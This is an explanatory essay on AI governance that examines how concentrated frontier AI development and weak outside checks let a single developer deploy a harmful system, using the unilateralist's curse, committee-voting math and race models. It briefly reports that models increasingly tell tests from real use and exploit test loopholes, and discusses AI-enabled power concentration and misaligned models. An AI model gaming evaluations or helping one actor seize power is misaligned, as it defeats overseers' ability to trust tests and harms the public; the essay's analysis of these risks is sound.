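# How concentrated power and weak regulation could let a single actor deploy a harmful AI system

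## The argument and its terms

Unilateral deployment occurs when one actor whom no one else can overrule puts an AI system into use. The actor is usually a company, and sometimes, in effect, the person who controls it. The subject is part of AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and firms steer the development of AI. The concern arises because a handful of firms build the most capable systems and mostly decide for themselves when a system is ready. Researchers ask whether one actor's error, ambition or haste could cause very large harm.

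BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, starts from the observation that a catastrophe may not require most decision-makers to choose badly. A minority may be enough, perhaps a single actor with good intentions. In numbered steps the argument runs:

1. Some AI systems, present or near, could cause large and perhaps irreversible harm.
2. Only a few actors can build such systems.
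3. In some of these actors, one person or a small group decides on deployment.
4. Few outside checks bind that decision. (A check is any person, body or rule that can delay, change or stop it: a regulator, a court, a law that demands a test first.)
5. So one bad decision can be enough to cause the harm.

The conclusion is about what can happen and gives no probability. A forecast would also need reasons to expect that somebody will make the bad decision. BlueDot Impact offers several: the consequences of a deployment are hard to assess, the first to deploy may expect to take most of the gains, and whoever deploys gets the benefits while bearing only a small part of the added risk.

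The argument depends heavily on the word "irreversible" in premise 1. If a company can withdraw a faulty model within a week and repair the damage, correcting the mistake afterwards is enough, and nobody needs the power to overrule the company beforehand. Premise 2 is not strictly necessary. With two hundred capable developers and no checks, one bad decision could still cause irreversible harm, and more people would be in a position to make it. But having few developers gives each bad decision wider reach. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations, points out that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it.

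### From training to deployment

The systems at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, answer expert questions and carry out tasks on a computer. This use of "frontier" dates from a July 2023 white paper, whose co-authors explain in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they meant highly capable models that could also have dangerous capabilities. Several laws and bills use a cruder test, based on whether training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That test is easy to apply but becomes less reliable over time, because developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computing power when people use it, which the training figure does not capture.

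Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then refines the model using selected examples and rewards for good answers. The developer tests the model between rounds, and for frontier models these tests usually include pre-deployment evaluations for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Finally, engineers build a system around the model, with an interface, filters and tools, and the company deploys it.

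The evaluations give whoever decides whether to release a model only partial evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. That may have been the right decision, but the companies made it themselves, under uncertainty.

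Deployment takes three forms. In a public release, anyone may use the model through a website or app, through a programming interface, or by downloading it. With limited access, the company admits only chosen customers or testers. With internal use, the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write software or do AI research. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. A model can therefore be in use for some time before outsiders learn what it can do. A rule that applies only at public release would come too late to prevent any harm that starts inside the company.

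Publishing a model with open weights, which lets anyone download its trained numbers, is the one deployment decision that a developer cannot reverse. A company that keeps the weights runs the model on computers it controls or rents, so it can correct the model, withdraw it or cut off a user. A downloaded copy runs on somebody else's machine, and the developer cannot make sure that users install a repair. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file can keep it, pass it on and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Open release also benefits researchers and smaller firms.

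### How the decision goes wrong

An actor can deploy a harmful system because it mistakenly believes the system is safe. BlueDot Impact suggests that overconfidence is especially likely where the good arguments for danger are complex, theoretical, or about catastrophes that have never happened. Many arguments about advanced AI fit this description.

An actor may also deploy a harmful AI system even though it understands the risk. Taking the risk can be in the actor's own interest, because it gets the profit or the lead over rivals while most of the possible damage falls on others.

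The third possibility is that the actor intends to harm others or gain power over them. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe the worst version, in which AI lets one actor or a small group disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. They observe that heads of state and company leaders have always depended on other people, such as generals, officials, boards and senior executives, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. An actor with loyal AI systems could depend less on these people.

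These motives are separate from the technical cause of the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish autonomous misalignment (a system pursues objectives its developers did not intend), harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. A developer might deploy a misaligned model because it misjudged the model, or because it knew of the danger and wanted to be first.

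The choice of check depends on the actor's motive. Better evaluations help an actor who is honestly mistaken about the risk. They do little about one who knows the risk and accepts it, though a penalty or a liability rule might change that actor's decision. Neither approach is likely to stop an actor who intends harm, so someone else must be able to stop the deployment. Intent to harm also fits best with internal use, since a person who wants power over others has reason to keep the strongest model private.

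### How few the actors are

Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the supply chain. Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. The companies that own the chips are one step up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share is approximate because the data miss some owners. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts the three largest providers' share of the global cloud computing market at 74%, but that figure is from 2023, although the brief has other data up to April 2026.

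Owning chips and building frontier models are different businesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A landlord of this kind could in principle act as a check on its tenant, though it earns money from the tenant's growth and may be a competitor as well. Estimates of what the five leading developers actually use appear in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which converts all chips into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100:

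| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts these five fleets together at probably less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to smaller developers, the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, and other uses. The leaders' share is rising. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% between them and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world's, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive.

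The number of model developers depends on which ones are counted. The OECD found 47 developers of language models in April 2026, against 9 in January 2024. Only 8 of them reached what it calls the economic frontier, the best performance available at a given price, up from 2 three years earlier. Developers typically stay there for a few months. A cheap model of middling ability can be on that frontier, so fewer than 8 firms probably have the most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) refers to roughly five frontier labs. "A few" is therefore a fair description in premise 2, though the leading firms change places often and others follow close behind.

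### Few deciders or many

The developers that follow the leaders create the central difficulty of the subject. When only a few developers have the capability, each has little to restrain it, because few rivals can match its systems and governments may depend on its services. As more developers gain the capability, no single firm dominates, but each new developer could make a bad decision, and the most optimistic of them may set the outcome for everyone, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse.

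AI capabilities have tended to spread quickly. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model of then unprecedented size, the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size. Within roughly another half-year, some six developers had done the same, by BlueDot Impact's count, though some of these models performed much worse than GPT-3. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. One remedy BlueDot Impact lists is to slow the spread, so that fewer actors can decide alone to deploy a harmful system. But it adds that some researchers fear overly centralised development could lead to authoritarian rule with the help of AI, or to the lasting imposition of bad values.

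Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described the same difficulty from the developer's side and named it the "deployment problem". A company close to building an extremely powerful and possibly dangerous system may cause a global catastrophe if it hurries, but if it waits, someone less careful may get there first. A company that makes its own system safe must still decide what to do about others that have not. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the runners. He hopes cautious actors will stay strong enough to contain incautious ones, which means holding back a system until it is safe and then urgently deploying it to help defend against the rest.

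On that view, deploying a system unilaterally can sometimes be the responsible choice. But each developer would have to judge how safe its own system is and how dangerous everyone else's are, with poor information and a strong motive to conclude that its own is safer. Karnofsky acknowledges this bias. A reckless company and a careful one could give the same reason for going first, and an outsider would have difficulty telling them apart.

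### Where people disagree

Premise 1 draws the most direct objections. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that many scenarios of extinction or permanent loss of human control depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise. Each step needs its own evidence, including the first failure, its spread and the failure of every attempt at recovery. Proving that AI could cause severe disruption does not establish that it could end civilisation. They do not conclude that the danger is unreal, and their objection does not refute a less extreme version of premise 1, in which the harm is very large but humanity recovers.

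The OECD's evidence on premise 2 is mixed. The leading model has changed repeatedly and prices have fallen by nearly 80% since January 2024, which suggests that no firm's position is secure. But its economists expect the structural risks to competition to grow, because chips, data and skilled people remain concentrated. Whether premise 3 holds varies by firm, depending on the founders' voting rights and the board's powers. Stead and Hobbs's point about coalitions counts against it for now, because a chief executive who needs engineers and directors to cooperate does not decide entirely alone.

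People disagree about whether premise 4 is accurate and about whether what it describes is a problem. Companies can point to their safety frameworks, which are written policies on which capabilities call for which precautions. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Companies are also subject to ordinary tort, contract and criminal law. But Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary and find little outside assessment of whether firms follow their frameworks. The industry's own coordinating body, the Frontier Model Forum, lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, according to a proposal in Lawfare for giving such a body legal force. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and expressly barred any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing,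 according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. People who share that priority can accept premise 4 as accurate without seeing a problem in what it describes.

People also disagree about why developers would make a bad decision. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common view that every company wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, some developers would continue even if their rivals offered to stop, and a mutual promise of restraint would reduce the risk less than the common view implies.

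## Why one mistaken developer is enough

A developer can deploy a harmful system through honest error, without being greedy, reckless or hurried. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows this with a short mathematical model in which several actors can each take the same step alone. Every actor wants only the common good, and each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The unilateralist's curse is that even if most actors see that the step would do harm and hold back, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens.

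"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly expected little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Austin could act alone, so it made no difference how many other landowners would have advised against it.

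The idea comes from auction theory. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much, and the overpayment tends to grow with the number of bidders. Averaging a large group's estimates often works well because individual errors cancel out, but the highest estimate moves further above the truth as the group grows. Where anyone can act alone, whether someone acts depends on that highest estimate.

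### The model

Suppose N actors are considering the same step, whose true value to the common good is V*. V* is negative if the step does net harm. No actor knows V*, so each relies on an estimate equal to V* plus an error. The errors are independent of one another and have the cumulative distribution function F, so F(x) is the chance that an error is at most x. Each actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

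When V* is negative, an actor goes ahead only if its error is larger than −V*, which has the probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that it rightly holds back is F(−V*), and the chance that all N hold back is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one wrongly acts is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor goes wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes wrong rises to 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 97% with twenty, even though all of them are equally good judges. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that P approaches 1 as N grows, as long as an error large enough to hide the harm is possible.

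V* = −1 means that the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it, whatever their absolute size. If the harm is three times the typical error, even twenty actors have less than a 3% chance of including one who misses the harm. So the curse matters little for steps that are plainly terrible, but a great deal for a step that might be catastrophic and about which informed people disagree widely. Deploying a new frontier model can be such a step.

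### Two cases from AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, as The Decoder recounts. Connor Leahy, who had built a replica, explained in *Addendum* that he would keep it private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built their own replica and published its weights, as they describe in *OpenGPT-2*. MIT Technology Review reported that when OpenAI released more of its work, some researchers argued that the replications had already made withholding it pointless. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and its release was probably not a mistake, but the least cautious of the developers able to build it decided the outcome for the others.

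In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to restrict a similar model to selected companies. Neither company could be sure that its restraint would keep such abilities scarce. The security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights. Anthropic then argued that the model's free availability poses a major cyberattack risk, according to the press summary *Media Monitor* (2026).

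People disagree about whether Z.ai made a mistake. Some security experts told Fortune (2026) that even Mythos would do more good if it were publicly available, because every defender could then use it to find and fix flaws. In the model's terms, they think V* is positive.

There may also be no single correct V*. A May 2025 comment on the forum post *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* attributes the dispute over AI's pace to different forecasts and different weights on economic growth, rather than to a failure of coordination. Different forecasts can produce the curse even without a conflict of interest. But if two developers agree on every fact and value the results differently, their disagreement is not an error the formula can measure.

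### Checks and committees

Bostrom and colleagues' formula does not include outside checks, but they are easy to add. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from a study. Suppose each developer's wrong decision must get past a check that stops 80% of such decisions, independently for each developer. One actor's chance of a wrongful deployment then falls from 16% to about 3%. Alternatively, suppose there is no outside check, but each firm replaces its single decider with three people who judge independently and vote. If each person has a probability p = 16% of being wrong, the firm goes wrong only when at least two of them do. The probability of that is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 7%.

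| Number of developers | One decider each, no check | Check that stops 80% | Majority of three in each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 12% | 24% |
| 5 | 58% | 15% | 30% |
| 20 | 97% | 47.5% | 75% |

Five developers with such a check are about as safe as one developer without it. With twenty developers, the same check leaves a nearly even chance that at least one wrong decision gets through, and it would have to stop about 95% of wrong decisions to bring that chance back to 16%. Oversight that is adequate for a few firms can therefore fail as more firms become capable, even if nobody relaxes it.

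The result also depends on whether the checks fail independently. Suppose one body judges the question once for all developers and has a 20% chance of missing the danger. Twenty developers then produce a wrongful deployment about 19% of the time, compared with 47.5% when each developer is checked separately, because there are no longer twenty checks that could each miss the danger. But if that one body is wrong, no other check will stop any of the developers.

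### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. If an actor cares about the common good and could take a step alone, they should become less likely to take it, by enough that the group no longer acts more often than it should. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow this principle.

The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If five developers pooled everything and acted on the average of their estimates, the 58% chance in the example would fall to just over 1%. In practice, communication takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and people who have heard all the same arguments often still disagree. Sharing can also itself be dangerous, for instance when the actors are deciding whether to reveal how to build a weapon.

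Even without communicating, each actor can raise its threshold for acting. A careful bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth, because winning would mean that everyone else thought it worth less. A developer can reason in the same way. Its decision to go ahead makes a difference only if all the others have declined, and their refusal is evidence that it has overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above about 1.

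At that threshold, at least one of four actors takes a harmful step with V* = −1 about 9% of the time, instead of 50%. They lose little by being cautious, since at least one of them still takes a good step with V* = +1 about 94% of the time. But everyone must follow the rule. If one of the four still acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a mistake rises to more than 21%. Each actor must also know roughly how many others there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this kind of reasoning well.

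The last remedy is deference. An actor can keep its own opinion but leave the decision to the group or to an institution, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people decide, cuts the risk from 58% to one person's 16%. A majority vote among the five cuts it to about 3%. One precedent dates from 1974, when American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

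Deferring to a group raises the problem of who belongs to it. A country's laws can restrain its own developers, but if each country decides for itself, the outcome depends on the most optimistic country instead of the most optimistic firm. A vote among capable developers would leave out the millions of people whom the decision affects. It would also leave out anyone who had judged the technology too dangerous and therefore never built it, so the vote would be biased towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2013 version that better coordination can strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. The same concern applies to a committee of the leading AI companies.

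### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Most cities could afford to pump sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the planet, yet it seems very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Governments settle such questions in long, tedious negotiations, where they have to share information. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless. In the formula, p is already small because institutions stop most wrong decisions later.

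He makes three exceptions. Tail risks, which combine a small probability with enormous harm, are so rare that institutions have no practice with them. Reviewers used to ordinary laboratory research may not be equipped to judge an experiment that makes a flu virus more dangerous. Data are also scarce, so people rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. This wider spread of conclusions makes the curse worse. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles in the running example, the risk with five actors rises from 58% to 84%.

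Under-regulated areas are another exception. When companies put lead into petrol in the 1920s, governments had no efficient way to catch pollution, so the designer's judgement was the last safeguard. The last exception is new technology, which governments seldom regulate in advance. A very large company can supply a product to so many people at once that a later ban becomes unlikely, while a small company's mistake is easier to reverse.

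Armstrong names future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three, so his reply leaves the argument about frontier models mostly intact. But his reply does make the argument depend on the lack of an AI equivalent of drug trials. If legislators and regulators create one, a developer's mistake will matter much less, and the developer's excessive optimism may even be useful.

### Unilateral action that turned out well

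The most obvious objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from mavericks their contemporaries opposed, and that a principle of conformity might have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and others. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so another reason not to act would do harm in most fields.

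The formula is compatible with this because it describes only harmful steps. When a step is good, having many actors who are free to take it helps, since at least one almost certainly will. If half of all proposed steps are worth +1 and half −1, five actors who decide freely take nearly all the good steps and 58% of the bad ones, for an average gain of 0.21 per proposal. That is better than banning every step, which gains nothing. But a majority vote among the same five gains 0.47, so unilateral action can do good on balance and still be far too common.

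Free action can be worse than a ban when losses are large. If each bad step did twice as much harm and the chances of error stayed the same, free action would be slightly worse than doing nothing. Some readers made this point in reply to the essay, arguing that unilateral action may be beneficial until a technology arrives whose effects are global and irreversible. The essay's answer is that people already understand the dangers of technologies such as weapons. That answer is hard to apply to frontier models, since informed people disagree about their dangers.

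Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations of the historical record. People may remember the successes better than the failures. Earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their timidity. The American public might have sided with Ellsberg even if his colleagues would have outvoted him. They also suggest that science may now have little bias against acting alone, because it honours originality and being first, which would leave little timidity for the curse to offset. Whether that holds inside a given AI company is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a founder and an employee who is considering whether to object.

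### Vetoes

If any one of several actors can block a step, the curse works in reverse and the most pessimistic actor decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto most resolutions. With the same errors as before, five actors with vetoes will block a good step with V* = +1 about 58% of the time. A legislature that gave five agencies separate vetoes over deployment would replace a bias toward deployment with a bias against it.

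*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) considers n people who each independently approve a project with probability p. The project goes ahead if at least k of them approve. The probability of this is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. Setting k = 1 gives the unilateral case, in which one approval is enough, and k = n gives everyone a veto. Raising k lets through fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

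They show that a simple majority is best when people are equally likely to make either kind of mistake and a project picked at random would on average break even. If bad projects are more common or more harmful, and people are at least as prone to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, the best rule requires at least a majority and possibly more. In the three-person example, with good and bad projects equally frequent, unanimity becomes better than a majority once a bad deployment does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Anyone who believes that a mistaken deployment could be catastrophic will therefore want a high threshold for approval. The case for that threshold depends on this belief, so someone who thinks the worst outcomes are modest and reversible should prefer a simple majority.

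Wrongly blocking a model is also easier to reverse than wrongly publishing its weights. If a cautious committee blocks a model today, the company can still release it next month, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Delay still does some harm, particularly if the model would have helped defenders repair their software.

### Errors that developers share

The formula multiplies independent chances, but AI developers are not independent because they hire from the same universities, read the same research and use similar tests. If their errors were identical, the risk from five or fifty developers would be 16%, the same as from one. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two developers' errors, the risk falls from 58% to about 41% for five developers, and from 97% to about 65% for twenty. The original example therefore overestimates the risk when developers tend to make the same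 mistakes.

Correlation also weakens the remedies. Three committee members who share every error are no better than one, so their vote leaves the risk at 16% rather than the 7% it would be if their errors were independent. An outside evaluator who relies on the developer's own tests likewise shares any errors in those tests. The problem may grow as AI takes over more safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents with shared weights, training processes and data will produce more correlated research than people do, and that reviewers will find its errors harder to spot.

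Pooling opinions would not remove a bias that all developers share. If they all overestimate the value of deployment by half a standard deviation, each goes wrong 31% of the time in the running example, and at least one of five independent developers goes wrong 84% of the time. Only someone outside the group, or contrary evidence, could correct the bias.

### One question or many attempts

In the model, all actors face the same question, such as whether a potentially dangerous technique is safe to publish, and once one of them has published it, a second publication adds little. Many AI deployments differ because each developer builds its own system with its own faults, so each new system adds another chance of failure.

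Suppose that every system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, that these chances are independent, and that everyone knows the figure. The chance of at least one disaster is then 23% with five deployments and 64% with twenty. The arithmetic resembles that of the unilateralist's curse, but here nobody has misjudged the risk, so shared deliberation would only confirm the 5% figure. Developers can lower the overall risk by making each system safer or deploying fewer of them, and a vote helps only if it leads to one of these.

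The number of companies also matters less in this case. One company that deploys twenty such systems creates the same 64% risk as twenty companies that together deploy one each. A monopoly would remove the disagreement that drives the unilateralist's curse, but it would reduce the risk from repeated attempts only if it made fewer attempts or took more care.

Some writers also use the name for a strategic effect. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to deploy first as the potential disaster becomes more severe. That developer is responding to a competitor, whereas the actors in the original model make mistakes even without one.

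## How competition pushes a developer to deploy early

A developer that judges the risk of its system correctly may still deploy too early because it expects a rival to deploy first. If it waits, it loses the lead, and the disaster it hoped to avoid may happen anyway. Several formal models describe this situation. In most of them competition reduces safety, but their results differ on how much, and on whether having fewer competitors would help.

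### When precautions cost speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

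A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 2, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

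Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster, ε, but the team causes that disaster only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Gain and cost balance when

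s = µ/(en)

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to win, so a flaw in its own system matters less to it. The reward for edging ahead stays the same, so safety falls.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. At µ = 2 their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

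| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to drop precautions. This complicates the case for developers being more open about their capabilities, but the model gives no reason to keep the results of safety tests secret.

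More teams can also lower the risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. However, the model leaves out the added risk from many separate deployments, because it assumes that only the winner's system can fail.

### Why a larger disaster may deter nobody

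It seems natural that a sufficiently terrible disaster would make everyone hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it would not if the disaster would hit both rivals equally. The paper describes two rivals close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. V is the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, and I the cost of deploying it. S is the share of V that goes to whoever comes second, and D is the loss that each rival suffers in a disaster. The rival that deploys first can expect

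L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other can expect

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The second rival avoids the cost of deploying but bears the same loss if disaster occurs. Each rival prefers to go first when L is greater than F. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both formulas and cancels out, so this happens when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

With illustrative values of I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0, this threshold is 12.5. A developer without a rival would deploy only if it expected a gain, so V would have to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 62.5. A planner who adds up the results for both rivals counts the disaster twice and waits until V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, or 112.5. Including losses to the public would raise the planner's threshold further.

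At V = 40, the rival that goes first expects to lose 18 and the other expects to lose 40. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. If D doubles to 400, the planner's threshold rises to 212.5 and the lone developer's to 112.5, while the racing developer's stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

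The cancellation depends on what a developer expects to happen if it waits. The paper compares deploying first with the rival deploying an equally unsafe system at the same moment instead. But it also assumes that a system is more likely to be safe after more research time. If the rival in the example would wait until its system was 95% likely to be safe, the developer that held back would expect to lose 10, which is better than losing 18 by deploying now. If the rival would never deploy, the developer would lose nothing by holding back. In both cases the size of the disaster affects the decision again, as it does in nuclear deterrence, where the paper assumes that a side that does not strike first survives.

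A model from the research organisation RAND covers an earlier stage, when both sides can still choose whether to race. According to *Strategic Preemption*, mutual restraint is stable in that model once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND nonetheless expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration. Much therefore depends on whether each developer believes the other is about to deploy anyway.

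Monitoring could make a developer believe its rivals are closer or further behind than it had thought. The leader can take its time if inspectors confirm that its rival is years away. But if they report that the leader is almost ready, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system for fear of losing everything.

### How strong each pressure is

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each motive contributes to the race. In the paper's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The race starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75%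 probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the race would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%, because safety research would have more time to catch up.

Gan asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company demands about 8.3 points, which Gan divides into three parts:

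| Reason to hurry | Reduction demanded for a month's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Discounting: money is worth more now than later | 0.25 |
| Harm to others: each company counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0.50 |
| The contest: arriving early improves the odds of market leadership | 7.5 |

For N companies, the total is Nr + κ(N − 1)q, where r is the monthly discount rate, q is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly early arrival is linked to winning. With Gan's value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

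Gan derived the contest's 7.5 points from an assumption rather than from market data. Gan assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever impatience and disregard for harm to rivals leave unexplained. The calculation still shows that, under the model's other assumptions, those two motives are far too weak to explain such a fast race.

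The contest's share of the risk of catastrophe is less clear. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then brings only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

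The 75% starting point is a judgement, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Starting from 25% instead lowers the contest's average share to 44%, which makes disregard for harm to others the larger part. Karnofsky's view that some companies would continue even if their rivals stopped also counts against Gan's result, because companies in the model almost stop capability research once the contest disappears.

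If one company alone slows to the pace that the common rule would set for all three, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring.

Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan estimates that the accord leaves the pace of the race unchanged. Audits could lead companies to do more safety work. If each raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on capability research would lower it to about 4% at the same level of safety research.

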